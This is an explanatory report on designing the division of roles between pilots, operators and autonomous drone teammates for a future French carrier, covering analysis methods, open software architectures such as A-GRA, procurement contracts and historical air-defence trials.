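1. Set out the system's purposes, the values it must respect, and the functions and equipment that serve them. One purpose of the uncrewed aircraft was to add to the force's knowledge of the battle area. The values included preserving human life and conserving resources.
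2. Work out what has to happen in each phase of the mission, from hangar to hangar, and what somebody must notice, judge and decide.
3. List the strategies for each activity. Someone looking for an electronic fault can guess a cause, work out what symptoms it would produce, and compare these with the real ones. One person could do all of this, or two could share it.
4. Work out who could do each part, whether a person or a machine.
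5. Check what people need to see, know and practise, given the limits of human thinking.

Elix and Naikar's model describes the equipment in general terms, such as "sensor" and "fuel system", so planners could draw up a similar model before choosing a supplier.

For the fourth step, Naikar and Elix apply six criteria: regulations, safety, access to information and controls, coordination, competence and workload. They illustrate the criteria with the Australian air force's future maritime surveillance aircraft. Regulations require the captain to be one of the flying crew, so any task that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons, stays on the flight deck. Safety requires two people to pilot the aircraft, although one could manage. Only people at the aircraft's four stations with windows can look for targets by eye.

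The resulting diagram shows who can do each task, and the crew chooses among them on the day. With one person at each of the four windows, any one or more of them could keep the lookout, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. If an electrical failure disabled the sensors, the crew could also put more people at the windows.

Naikar and Elix want designers to support this flexibility because crews already use it. They cite a field study of American aircraft carriers, which have a strict formal hierarchy. In complex operations, junior sailors with the best information made critical decisions without asking their superiors. They could not have done this if a control room had shown that information only to officers.

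Flexibility costs money, though, since every extra person who may do a task needs training and perhaps a display. On the P-8A, the two most obvious designs were to let the whole crew operate the uncrewed aircraft or to restrict it to one or two people. Elix and Naikar found a drawback with each candidate operator. The tactical commanders knew how to employ an aircraft but could be very busy. An acoustic operator might lose track of a submarine while handling the drone. The operators of the radar and other non-acoustic sensors had the lightest workload but the least experience. None of them could fly an aircraft, so the choice also depended on how much of the flying the drone would do itself. The Australian air force accepted the resulting design for further development.

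### A crew for an aircraft on paper

Australia had already used the method for a whole crew. In *Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex Systems*, Naikar, Pearce and colleagues (2003) describe how they designed the team for a new airborne early-warning and control aircraft, which watches a large area by radar and directs fighters. When they did this work, the aircraft existed only as a concept, with no mock-up or simulator.

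The team was designed so that its size, levels of command and members' jobs could change. One version has seven people, most of whom can do two or three jobs. A deputy takes over administrative work when the mission commander needs to concentrate. At other times, the deputy can control fighters, watch the radar picture, or relieve others so they can rest.

The air force adopted the design, and its experts judged it better than the other team designs they had considered. The analysis also led the Defence Department to change the aircraft's technical specifications to suit the team. Because it did so before signing the contract, the changes cost the government nothing.

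This is good evidence that planners can design a crew early enough to influence the aircraft, but much weaker evidence that they designed the right crew. Naikar acknowledges that nobody has shown that the team was effective, or that another method would have produced a worse one. Flying the finished aircraft would not show this either, because good displays might help a crew do well however it was organised. The Defence Department took separate precautions in case the design proved unsuitable.

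Several groups of engineers design different parts of a warship at once, and the people studying the crew have to influence all of them. Bisantz, Roth and colleagues (2003) addressed this problem for a future American surface combatant in *Integrating cognitive analyses in a large scale system design*. They built tables that cross-referenced their analysis with the other design teams' functional analyses, so that engineers could trace a design feature back to the work it was meant to support. The results fed into recommendations on automation and human roles, and into the first display prototypes for the ship's combat command centre. Engineers can ignore recommendations more easily than a changed specification, but with the tables they could at least check what work would be affected.

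### Drawing knowledge out of pilots

Analysts who study a mission's limits thoroughly can still miss tasks that become obvious only in flight. With PRODEC, a method used in France, they look for these tasks by having experts work with a rough version of the machine. The name combines "procedural", for the sequences of tasks that experts describe, and "declarative", for the functions that people and machines could each perform.

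*The machine as a partner* describes how researchers used PRODEC on a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. The project, MOHICAN, was part of Man-Machine Teaming, the French programme managed by Dassault and Thales. The work went through a repeating cycle:

1. Expert pilots described missions in interviews, forms and group sessions. The researchers broke these down into three processes that run throughout a flight, such as piloting, and eight that start when needed, such as avoiding ground-based air defences.
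2. From these they derived 21 functions. For each one, they recorded its role, the conditions in which it applies and the resources it needs, then proposed a division between pilot and assistant.
3. They built the assistant into an existing combat flight simulator. Pilots gave it requests by voice or from a menu, and a person behind the scenes played some of the parts that the software could not.
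4. Three fighter pilots flew missions of about an hour, which included ground attack and interception of other aircraft.
5. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions, eye movements and heart rates, and compared what they did with what the task list had predicted.
6. They changed the list and the assistant, then started another round, until they were satisfied with the functions and the measures.

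The project went through five rounds, each harder than the last, and three versions of the assistant. After the first round, the researchers found that the pilot needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, so they added these to the next version. The pilots trusted the assistant with this on easier missions, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became harder and took up more of their attention, which is probably when a pilot needs the reminders most. The researchers then developed a running estimate of the pilot's workload, which closely followed the heart-rate measurements, and built it into the last version.

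*The machine as a partner* calls the study "essentially methodological" and PRODEC a work in progress. Its measures of trust and collaboration still need calibration, and certifying software that learns remains a major problem. Only three pilots took part. The missions, the assistant and the pilots' experience with it changed between rounds, so the results cannot show how much each affected trust.

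The discovery of the missing reminder is more convincing than the measurements, because a single pilot can reveal a gap. But pilots describe missions from their experience of current aircraft, so PRODEC seems better suited to pairing the Rafale F5 with its first drone than to a fighter for the 2040s.

### Reusable sketches of teamwork

Team design patterns describe in a standard form how two performers will share a task, which a list of tasks and possible performers does not show. *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, by van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues, proposed a library of these patterns so that designers could reuse earlier solutions to familiar problems.

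van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, draw such patterns as simple diagrams. They are mainly interested in decisions with moral weight, but the same arrangements suit ordinary tasks:

- The machine does the task alone.
- A person and a machine do it together, for example when software compares plans for a commander.
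- The machine does it while a person watches, and the person takes over in circumstances that they have agreed.
- A person decides beforehand, and the machine applies the decision during the mission.
- A person decides beforehand and again just before the action.

The operator of a drone that searches an area at low altitude could watch its pictures and send it higher when civilians appear, or could forbid it before take-off from flying low over civilians. An operator who watches has current information but needs a working link and may have little time to think, while one who decides beforehand has more time but knows less about what the drone will meet. The patterns also show staffing needs, because an arrow marked "takes over" means that someone must reserve part of their attention for the whole mission.

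In an early Dutch trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission, in which teams of three soldiers worked with five robots. Some said control over the robots mattered but should not require them to approve many of the robots' actions, so the designers added a requirement to limit communication. The designers had not yet chosen a pattern, so the trial helped them write requirements but did not test the patterns.

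Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Afraid I Can’t Do That, Dave*, tested a pattern in which a team member who meets a task can ask a more suitable member to take it over. They described the pattern on a form that lists its steps, benefits and drawbacks, and when to use it. Teams of five software agents then used it in a simulated search for fires, leaks and broken equipment aboard a warship. Teams that exchanged tasks according to skill finished 46% sooner than teams with a fixed division of tasks in the easy version, and 43% sooner in the difficult one. Agents that also considered distance and workload were somewhat slower than those that considered only skill, perhaps because the researchers had set the thresholds badly.

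Those agents had perfect knowledge of one another's abilities, which no pilot will have of a drone. In a second experiment, people worked with agents that either explained their requests and replies or did not. Explanations gave people a more accurate picture of the agents' abilities, but the teams performed no better. Since people used the pattern in both conditions, the experiment does not show whether the pattern itself helps a mixed team.

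Schraagen has developed patterns for making the members of a mixed team observable, predictable and directable, the three central properties of coactive design. Planners can use these properties to work out what each member must see.

### A fighter with three teammates

Suppose a fighter with one pilot leads three unarmed teammates from the carrier France Libre along a coast to look for mobile air-defence launchers. Operators aboard the carrier can also direct the teammates while the links work. The table gives an invented division of roles that assumes only that the teammates can fly safely by themselves.

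| Task and purpose | Who may do it | Who supports | What each must see | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the area, to cover all of it before fuel runs low | Operators, pilot or teammates | The others check for gaps | All: assigned areas, searched areas and fuel | Each teammate keeps its last area |
| Fly the teammates, to avoid the ground and other aircraft | Teammates | Pilot can order them away | Teammates: terrain and nearby aircraft. Pilot: their positions and next turns | Each teammate stays in its own height band |
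| Search with sensors, to find launchers without revealing the aircraft | Teammates or operators | Pilot decides when radars may transmit | Teammates: the rule on transmitting. People: where each sensor is pointing | Teammates use only sensors that do not transmit |
| Identify contacts, to tell launchers from lorries | Operators, teammates, or the pilot for a few contacts | The others can question the answer | All: the image, its age, the proposed identity and any doubt about it | Teammates store images and mark contacts as unconfirmed |
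| Avoid threats, to save the aircraft and continue the search | Teammates or pilot | Operators pass on warnings from other ships | Teammates: the threat's position and range. Pilot: the new route | Teammates leave by a route that the planners chose before take-off |
| Report, so that ships learn of launchers in time to act | Operators, or the pilot if the carrier is out of contact | Teammates supply images and positions | Operators and pilot: which contacts a person has confirmed | Teammates send a short message through any friendly aircraft nearby, or bring the recordings home |

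The six criteria determine who is left out of each row. Workload excludes the pilot from the second task, because the pilot cannot fly three other aircraft in addition to the fighter. The operators cannot choose an escape route because their instructions might arrive too late. Only people may issue the report, because the example assumes a navy rule that a person must vouch for information that other ships will act on. If the navy dropped that rule, machine teammates could also issue the report.

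The patterns then describe how the members share each task. Threat avoidance, for instance, combines two patterns. While the link works, the pilot can watch and take over. Once the link fails, the teammates apply a decision that people made before take-off.

### Changing the machine

Suppose the first teammates have weak software. They can follow a search pattern and photograph anything the size of a vehicle, but they cannot reliably identify what they photograph or plan a new route. Later, the navy installs software that can do both.

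| Task | Weak machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the area | Operators do it before take-off, and the pilot makes changes | Teammates do it and adjust it in flight, while operators check |
| Fly the teammates | Teammates | No change |
| Search with sensors | Teammates, in a fixed pattern | Still the teammates, which return to suspicious places |
| Identify contacts | Operators | Teammates, with operators checking doubtful contacts |
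| Avoid threats | Pilot chooses a new route | Teammates choose, and the pilot can overrule them |
| Report | Operators | No change |

Three tasks move to a different person or machine: dividing the area, identifying contacts and avoiding threats. Each new holder was already on the list of those that may do the task, and the purposes stay the same. The teammates can also do better without a link. For example, the strong machine could fly around a threat and resume the search instead of leaving. Planners should therefore treat the entries for a failed link as the minimum they need, and revise them when the software proves capable of more.

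The change greatly affects how many operators are needed. Suppose each of three teammates photographs two objects a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to identify one. The weak machines create 120 seconds of work every minute, enough to keep two operators constantly busy. If the strong machines refer only one object in ten, and these difficult cases take a minute each, they create 36 seconds of work every minute, which one operator can handle.

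The link needs less capacity too. At 5 megabytes an image, sending all six images a minute takes an average of 4 megabits per second, while sending only the doubtful ones takes 0.4. But the strong machine needs more computing power and cooling aboard each teammate. A navy that wants to be able to use either machine has to provide the consoles and link for the weak one and the space and power for the strong one.

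The table also assumes that the fighter has a pilot. With the strong machine, the pilot's remaining work in this search is to supervise the teammates, decide when radars may transmit, and stand in for the carrier if contact fails. Planners might reasonably ask whether that work justifies sending a crewed fighter, and they could answer only by looking at the fighter's other missions, including the nuclear one.

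### How well the methods have been tested

The best experimental support for cognitive work analysis comes from display design. Naikar reviews controlled experiments in which people using displays based on the method performed better on complex or unfamiliar tasks and no worse on routine ones. The advantage remained when both the old and new displays used only letters and numbers, so it came from the information as well as the graphics. These results support using purposes and limits to decide what people should see, but they do not show that the method produces good crews.

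Naikar applies two practical tests to an analysis used for crew design, asking whether it influenced the project and whether it contributed something that standard methods could not. The analysis for the early-warning aircraft passes both, but an analysis could pass them and still lead to a bad crew design. A fair comparison would require testing crew designs from different methods in the same aircraft or simulator, and the project had neither the time nor the money for this. None of the studies of PRODEC or team design patterns described here makes such a comparison or follows a division of roles from design into service.

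Engineers may not use the analysis at all. *Integration of Cognitive Requirements into System Design* reports that designers of complex, first-of-a-kind systems rarely use such work effectively, and suggests this is partly because it does not specify what to build. Naikar says that cognitive work analysis is also hard to learn and to do well. A role table is easier for engineers to use, because an entry such as "operators must see the image and its age" leads directly to a display and a data link.

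The timing of the analysis matters as much as the method. The Australian analysts finished before the government signed the contract. French planners can still do that for the carrier's drones, but not for its hull.

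## How can the algorithms be left open in requirements, hardware and contracts?

A carelessly written requirement can fix the choice of algorithm before anyone has compared the alternatives. Suppose the French navy asked for machine teammates that use a neural network trained on 100,000 photographs to find missile launchers. A company with a better method could not offer it, and a company that met the requirement might still deliver software that mistakes lorries for launchers. The navy can avoid both problems by instead specifying what the software must achieve and how much harm a mistake would do.

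### Requirements by function and consequence

The Ministère des Armées adopted this method in its 2019 strategy. From the design phase onwards, engineers analyse the risks of each use of AI, identify the most critical functions, and set the level of trust and robustness each needs. That level is set before the technique is chosen, and it determines how suppliers must develop the software, how the state qualifies it and how closely users monitor it in service.

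A chart in the strategy pairs functions with techniques. The functions range from recommending films to contributing to flight safety. The techniques are rule-based systems, neural networks, and neural networks with a second algorithm that keeps their behaviour within bounds. For example, a neural network might plan a teammate's route while a much simpler program rejects any route that goes too low. Each pairing gets one of three verdicts:

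- The risk is acceptable.
- The risk is admissible with special measures, either technical or in how people use the system.
- The risk is inadmissible given current knowledge, and developers may not use that technique for that function.

Because the third verdict depends on current knowledge, the ministry can accept a technique later without changing the requirement. The table uses invented figures to apply the same reasoning to the carrier's teammates.

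| Function | Result of a mistake | What the navy could require |
|---|---|---|
| Sort recorded images after landing | Analysts see an important image late | Nine in ten launchers appear in the first tenth of the images |
| Report launchers during the flight | Ships act on a false report | At most one false report in 25 missions, counting people and software together |
| Keep clear of other aircraft | A collision | A minimum distance that holds after any single failure, shown by analysis as well as tests |

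The words "counting people and software together" leave the division of roles open. Three teammates that each photograph two objects a minute produce 720 images in a two-hour search. If nearly all the objects are lorries, and the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, it raises an average of 0.72 false alarms per mission. An operator who catches 95% of the false alarms lets through 0.036 per mission, or one in about 28 missions, which meets the requirement. Software that mistook one lorry in 20,000 for a launcher would meet it without an operator. The navy could start with an operator checking the alarms and later rely on the software alone, under the same requirement.

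The calculation is fragile, because the operator may mistake the same lorries for launchers as the software does. If the operator caught only 80% of the false alarms, there would be roughly one false report every seven missions. Software that never reported anything would meet the limit on false reports, so the navy also needs a limit on missed launchers.

A lower error rate takes more testing to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need to show the software about 3,000 lorries and see no mistakes. For a rate below one in 20,000, they need about 60,000 lorries.

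Under the French method, the state can require a person to validate the result at certain steps because the technique is too risky alone. This check can be dropped when a better technique arrives. Other decisions are left to people for different reasons, and a contract should state them separately so that nobody removes them as the software improves. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, although the uncrewed aircraft can carry out the firing sequence within limits set by the pilot.

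A requirement that names no technique can still exclude one through the standards it cites. The Ministère des Armées acknowledges that standards are never completely independent of technical solutions. Standards for critical software cover how engineers write and test a program as well as how it performs, and in 2019 they did not suit neural networks. For instance, engineers can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this with the millions of learned numbers in a network. A contract that cited those standards could therefore have excluded neural networks unintentionally.

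### Separating the mission from the flying

The US Air Force has made the fullest attempt to keep the algorithms replaceable, by buying mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. It wants about 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed and designed to operate alongside crewed aircraft. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

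Aircraft and software connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. A reference architecture divides a system into parts and fixes how they connect, but leaves the design of each part to its supplier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that every compliant aircraft has its own flight autonomy, closely tied to that airframe, and that any compliant mission autonomy must be able to connect to it. A company can then improve how the aircraft searches or fights without changing the software that keeps it in the air.

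The government owns A-GRA, so no supplier can change the interfaces to shut out its rivals. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that a consortium including the Air Force developed the standard interfaces, some reference code and a development kit for autonomy companies. Such interfaces have to define the meaning of each message as well as its format. If the mission software sends a height in metres and the flight software reads it as feet, the aircraft will fly at the wrong height even though the message arrived in the correct format.

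Future algorithms will also need training data. The Ministère des Armées wants its systems to include equipment that records sensor data, so that developers can train and test later software and investigators can trace faults. Designers have to provide for this equipment early, along with the other hardware margins. The ministry estimates that a Rafale produces 40 terabytes of data an hour. Sending the data from a two-hour flight over a link of 10 megabits per second would take about two years. The aircraft must therefore store its data until it lands or discard most of it in flight, and the rule for discarding it limits the data available to train later software.

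### One order, out and back

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot took control of a combat drone over a Nevada test range, a first for the programme, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The drone was an MQ-20, an older General Atomics aircraft that stood in for the new ones. With the equipment from that test and the software arranged as in A-GRA, an order to search an area would travel roughly like this:

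1. The pilot chooses the task and marks the area on a tablet in the cockpit.
2. The F-22's GRACE module, which SOFX's *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone Wingman From Cockpit in First-of-Its-Kind Demo* describes as part of the communications chain, passes the order on.
3. A tactical data link and software-defined radios carry it to the drone. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* identifies both as L3Harris products.
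4. The drone's mission autonomy turns the order into a plan for where to fly and which sensors to use.
5. It sends the flight autonomy standard requests, such as a heading, a height and a speed.
6. The flight autonomy moves the controls, keeps the aircraft within safe limits, and reports its position and condition.
7. The mission autonomy adds what the sensors have found and sends a report back to the tablet.

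Another supplier's software could take over step 4 if it accepted the same orders and sent the same kinds of request. The pilot would not need a new tablet, but might notice that the drone searched the area differently.

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave orders to a YFQ-44A for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave high-level directives. According to 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, the software aboard interpreted and executed them.

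France can learn from how the US Air Force adapts the F-22, which is an old single-seat design like the naval Rafale. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First Fighters To Control Fighter Drone* quotes a budget request for kits of tablets, cables and related materials, a fairly cheap way to keep the cockpit open to later changes. But a tablet can show only a limited amount of information, as Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) point out in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, and the October test involved a single drone. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said the service still had to make a very complex battle simple for the pilot. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, treats this as a problem to solve before the drones can enter service.

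### Different software on the same aircraft

In February 2026, the Air Force reported that its two prototypes had flown with mission autonomy from different companies. The YFQ-42A flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, and an operator on the ground commanded it for more than four hours, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind.

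On 24 February, the YFQ-44A used two AI programs in one flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the aircraft took off, flew to a set point and completed a series of tests under Hivemind, then switched to Lattice, Anduril's own software, and repeated the tests before landing.

The flights support a narrower conclusion than the one in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, where the official in charge of the programme says that A-GRA "proves that we are not locked into a single solution". The flights described in detail covered two of the four possible combinations of two prototypes and two competing software programs. A Shield AI official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force had paired the company with Anduril for flight tests, while its Hivemind software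 flew General Atomics' aircraft in simulation. Northrop Grumman has since added some evidence by flying its own test aircraft under Hivemind and then switching back to Northrop's software.

Open Arsenal promises that users can swap software between aircraft in hours, while Shield AI's official said it takes weeks to integrate the company's software with a new aircraft. Both may be right, because integration is the slower part of the work. The YFQ-44A could switch programs in flight because engineers had already integrated both.

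The tests have become more demanding since then. In November, Hivemind flew several of the drones in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A third type, Northrop's YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight in the autumn, and the service wants 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

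### Buying the software separately

In June 2026, the Air Force ordered the General Atomics and Anduril aircraft into production and signed separate contracts for their mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets out the terms:

- Six companies belong to a pool, and the Air Force can buy software licences from any of them over six years.
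- Anduril, Collins and Shield AI receive money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.
- A supplier receives the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who use it. Their feedback and the software's performance in combat help determine the payment.
- Every supplier must keep its software compliant with A-GRA.

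Anduril is the best evidence that a newcomer can enter the competition. In February, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, and Anduril had apparently paid for the software itself. Four months later, Anduril was one of the three funded suppliers. But it had also built the aircraft on which it tested Lattice, whereas a small software company would have to persuade somebody to lend it an aircraft.

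Some French software contracts commit the supplier to types of work instead of a finished product, so the supplier is paid for effort whether or not sailors find the result useful. The American fee would correct that, but pilots might prefer software that behaves in a familiar way to software that finds more launchers, so the navy should combine pilots' opinions with measured results.

### The British approach

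Britain's Ministry of Defence owns PYRAMID, a reference architecture intended for the mission systems of many kinds of aircraft. It divides a mission system into software components and defines what each is responsible for, without prescribing the algorithm inside. This division is finer than A-GRA's, which separates mission software from flight software. In principle, an air force could replace the software that plans routes and keep the software that identifies contacts. But each extra boundary adds a connection to test, and a future algorithm that does both jobs may not fit the division.

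The UK Ministry of Defence's *FCAS Digital Strategy* covers the British programme, which shares its English name with SCAF. The strategy does not mention PYRAMID, but it calls for upgrades through an open architecture with agreed standards. It also says the programme must adapt in "hours and days, rather than weeks and months", but lists this as a challenge and leaves the means to a separate plan. The figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the American flights.

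The British strategy is more definite about authority. It creates a Digital Design Authority to keep data structures consistent across the programme. The ministry must be able to access the data it needs, exercise ownership over data, and stay independent enough to operate and support the system throughout its life. Britain is developing the crewed aircraft with Italy and Japan under common digital rules, but will obtain the uncrewed teammates through a national programme, so it will probably be able to change a teammate's software more freely than the fighter's.

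### What an open architecture can leave closed

An interface partly fixes who does what, because people and machines can exchange only the messages it allows. If the pilot can order a search but cannot choose a sensor, the machine will choose it, whichever software the navy installs. If the interface standard has no message for the evidence behind an identification, a future program could not show the pilot that evidence, even if it could generate a good explanation.

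It is hard to predict which messages people will want. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that pilots in American trials first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, then wanted less as they gained confidence. Designers can keep the detailed messages in the standard and let each display hide the ones its user does not need. They can also publish new versions that still accept the old messages. Both approaches make the standard longer over the years and give suppliers more to test, but this seems worthwhile because it allows a task to be moved back to the pilot.

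The pilot's software may also be less open than the drone's. In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 with software that Autonodyne, a Boston company, supplied under a sole-source contract, according to BriefGlance's *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software* (2026). If the orders sent from the pilot's tablet follow a published standard, the Air Force can replace Autonodyne's software later. Otherwise, only the drone's software will be open to competition.

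Safety approval is another obstacle, because it may apply to only one version of the software. The Air Force's answer is to update the mission autonomy without changing the safety-critical flight software. This works well for flight safety, but less well for controlling what the aircraft does on a mission. For example, a new version could fly safely and still enter airspace reserved for another formation. Cantwell reports that every crew in a large strike has to trust the drones to stay in their assigned blocks of airspace. The Air Force will therefore have to test the mission software too, and some updates may also need legal review.

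Openness multiplies this work because each supplier's updates have to be checked on each airframe. With two airframes and six suppliers each issuing one update a month, the Air Force would have 144 combinations of aircraft and version to check each year. With one main supplier it would have 24, which helps to explain why it plans to choose one. Recorded data can shorten some of the checks. A navy with 60,000 images of lorries that no supplier had seen could quickly test each new version on them, although this would not show how the drone behaves in formation.

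Mobility Engineering Technology reports that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating each supplier's software. But Anduril and General Atomics are now also in the pool of software suppliers, so each may have to help a rival's program run on its own aircraft. The flight on 24 February shows that Anduril could do this for Shield AI. A published interface makes obstruction harder, but the Air Force will need its own engineers to judge whether a delay has a technical or commercial cause.

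The Ministère des Armées observed in 2019 that anyone can obtain generic algorithms, but developers carefully guard their settings and training data. For critical systems such as weapons, the ministry wants to be able to audit the algorithms and any data used to train them, and to modify the software. A licence like the American one makes it easier to stop paying a poor supplier, but it does not by itself provide these rights. Hayhurst and colleagues add that a commander needs access to the data behind a drone's behaviour to judge how far to rely on the drone.

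If the current supplier alone receives the recordings from each flight, its software will improve while its rivals' stands still. After a few years, every alternative would be worse, so the navy could replace the supplier only in theory. The state can prevent this by owning the recordings and giving them to every competitor. Suppliers may argue that they did much of the labelling and ask for a higher price. It would be cheaper to settle this in the first contract, while several companies are still competing for it.

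France will find it harder than the United States to keep several suppliers in business, because the Americans can spread the cost over about 1,000 aircraft, while France Libre will carry only 30 combat aircraft of all kinds. The navy might be able to pay for two suppliers at most, but it could still own the interface and the recordings, and require the winner to show that another company's software can fly its drone. The combat standard that France and Germany promised in July 2026 could spread the cost over more aircraft, if the two countries can agree on the messages.

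## How can a division of roles be tested before the machine is built?

In 1936 the Royal Air Force expected radar to warn it of approaching bombers, but it had no working chain of radar stations and no method for using a warning to intercept them. Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, wanted to know how quickly fighters could reach a bomber if ground controllers learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. He proposed testing this with real aircraft, using position reports like those radar would later supply.

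### Biggin Hill, 1936–37

The trials started on 5 August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a small team of officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked on them for eighteen months to two years. Two navigation officers in the operations room calculated a course to bring the fighters to the bomber, allowing for the wind and the speeds of the aircraft.

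Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, describes how the task became harder in steps:

- At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height. The fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs.
- Then the bombers could change course whenever they liked. The navigators had to keep working out new courses, which caused delays, and some interceptions failed.
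- By April 1937 the bombers were also changing height and speed. In 85% of 20 trials, the navigators brought the fighters to within three miles of a bomber.

The last figure measures something easier than the first. A pilot might see a bomber three miles away on a clear day, but not at night or in cloud.

The trials also settled one division of roles. Early on, somebody suggested giving the navigators automatic equipment to calculate the fighters' course. The officers decided that a practised eye did better, at least at first. Tizard then gave them a rule simple enough to apply by eye, based on an imagined line joining the fighters to the bombers. If the bombers were flying at 40 degrees to that line, the fighters flew at 40 degrees to it from the other end, so that the two courses met to form a triangle with two equal sides. Without trials, planners comparing people with machines would probably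 have given this calculation to the machine.

Fighter Command adopted the resulting technique everywhere, and the trials also showed what plotting tables and other equipment an operations room needed. The defence of 1940 also needed the radar chain, the telephone network and the aircraft, so the Air Ministry gives the trials a lot of credit when it calls the result "the technique that won the Battle of Britain". Campbell has a stake too, because her father, Sholto Douglas, organised the trials for the Air Ministry. But she also reports that pilots gained confidence because the people on the ground always knew roughly where they were and could bring them home, a benefit nobody could have calculated in advance.

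The trials had no radar to work with until at least April 1937, so they could not show what errors it would produce. The real stations gave erratic bearings, and two of them could report the same aircraft in different positions. A separate team under E. C. Williams, at the radar research station at Bawdsey, used many test flights to work out how to combine the reports. It found that locating an aircraft by its measured distances from two stations worked better than relying on bearings. Sorting the reports became a separate job, with its own room and staff, before anything reached the controllers.

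Night fighting was another gap. The officers in charge were still reluctant to test night interception in April 1937, and Britain had no effective method until 1941, when fighters carried their own radar. The officers had learned little from success in daylight about whether controllers could bring a pilot close enough to intercept in the dark.

### RAND's copy of an air-defence centre

In the early 1950s RAND took the opposite approach, keeping its crews indoors and simulating the aircraft. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal history, describes a laboratory in Santa Monica that copied the air-defence direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, and parts of three early-warning stations. Mock radar screens showed air traffic that the staff had computed beforehand on IBM machines.

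The first crew, in 1952, was 28 college students. Military crews followed in 1953 and 1954. The staff gave each crew steadily harder traffic and told it how well it had done. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) reports that the crews eventually handled several times as much traffic as before, after learning to ignore unimportant information and shorten their procedures. Chapman writes that the four experiments each took about forty men and six weeks, but Marzocco's dates range from two weeks to four months. *Cogwheel* (Chapman and Weiner, 1955) confirms the figure of forty for the last crew.

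A crew's capacity depends partly on practice. Planners could put far too many consoles in a control room if they measured capacity on the first morning of a trial, or too few if they measured a crew that had trained on nothing else for six weeks. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* argues that complex systems perform as intended only if their designers and managers leave people room to adapt them. This supports giving a ship's crew several permitted ways to share a task.

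RAND had an easier job than the planners of a future carrier because it was copying an existing centre and knew how the radars behaved. The attackers were also unrealistically passive, since a computer generated their flights in advance. The staff worked out by hand what happened when a fighter met a bomber. *Simulating Systems Expertise* adds that the psychologists had to keep intervening in the system they were trying to observe. Some of the crews' success may therefore be due to the experimenters, who would not be aboard a real ship.

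The Air Force liked the results enough to turn the experiments into a training programme. In 1954 it tested equipment that displayed artificial aircraft on the screens of working radar stations, and found that the equipment needed changes. A corrected version passed a year later. By then engineers were developing SAGE, a computerised system that would take over much of the crews' work. Marzocco notes that a SAGE direction centre needed an operations crew of more than a hundred. Automation had increased the staff the Air Force needed, and the individual jobs required more skill.

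### Four ways to try a machine that does not exist

Planners today have four main ways to run such trials. They differ in which parts are real.

| Method | What is real | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden person plays the machine | The users and their task | What people ask for and what they want to see | The machine's speed, limits and mistakes |
| Simulator | The users, and often their screens and controls | Workload, awareness and performance over many missions | Faults that nobody programmed |
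| Wargame | The commanders' decisions | Which jobs commanders give the machines, and how an enemy might respond | The operators' workload from second to second |
| Surrogate aircraft | Flight, radio links and other air traffic | Whether links and procedures work outside the laboratory | The future aircraft's speed, sensors and software |

Having a hidden person play the machine is the cheapest method, because the trial can start before anyone has written software. In the French method PRODEC, a hidden person stood in for parts of the pilot's assistant. However, the person may understand more than the eventual software will. If an operator says "look behind that ridge again", a person understands which ridge, while the software may not. The trial will be more realistic if the person follows a written list of what the machine can understand and waits a few seconds before each answer.

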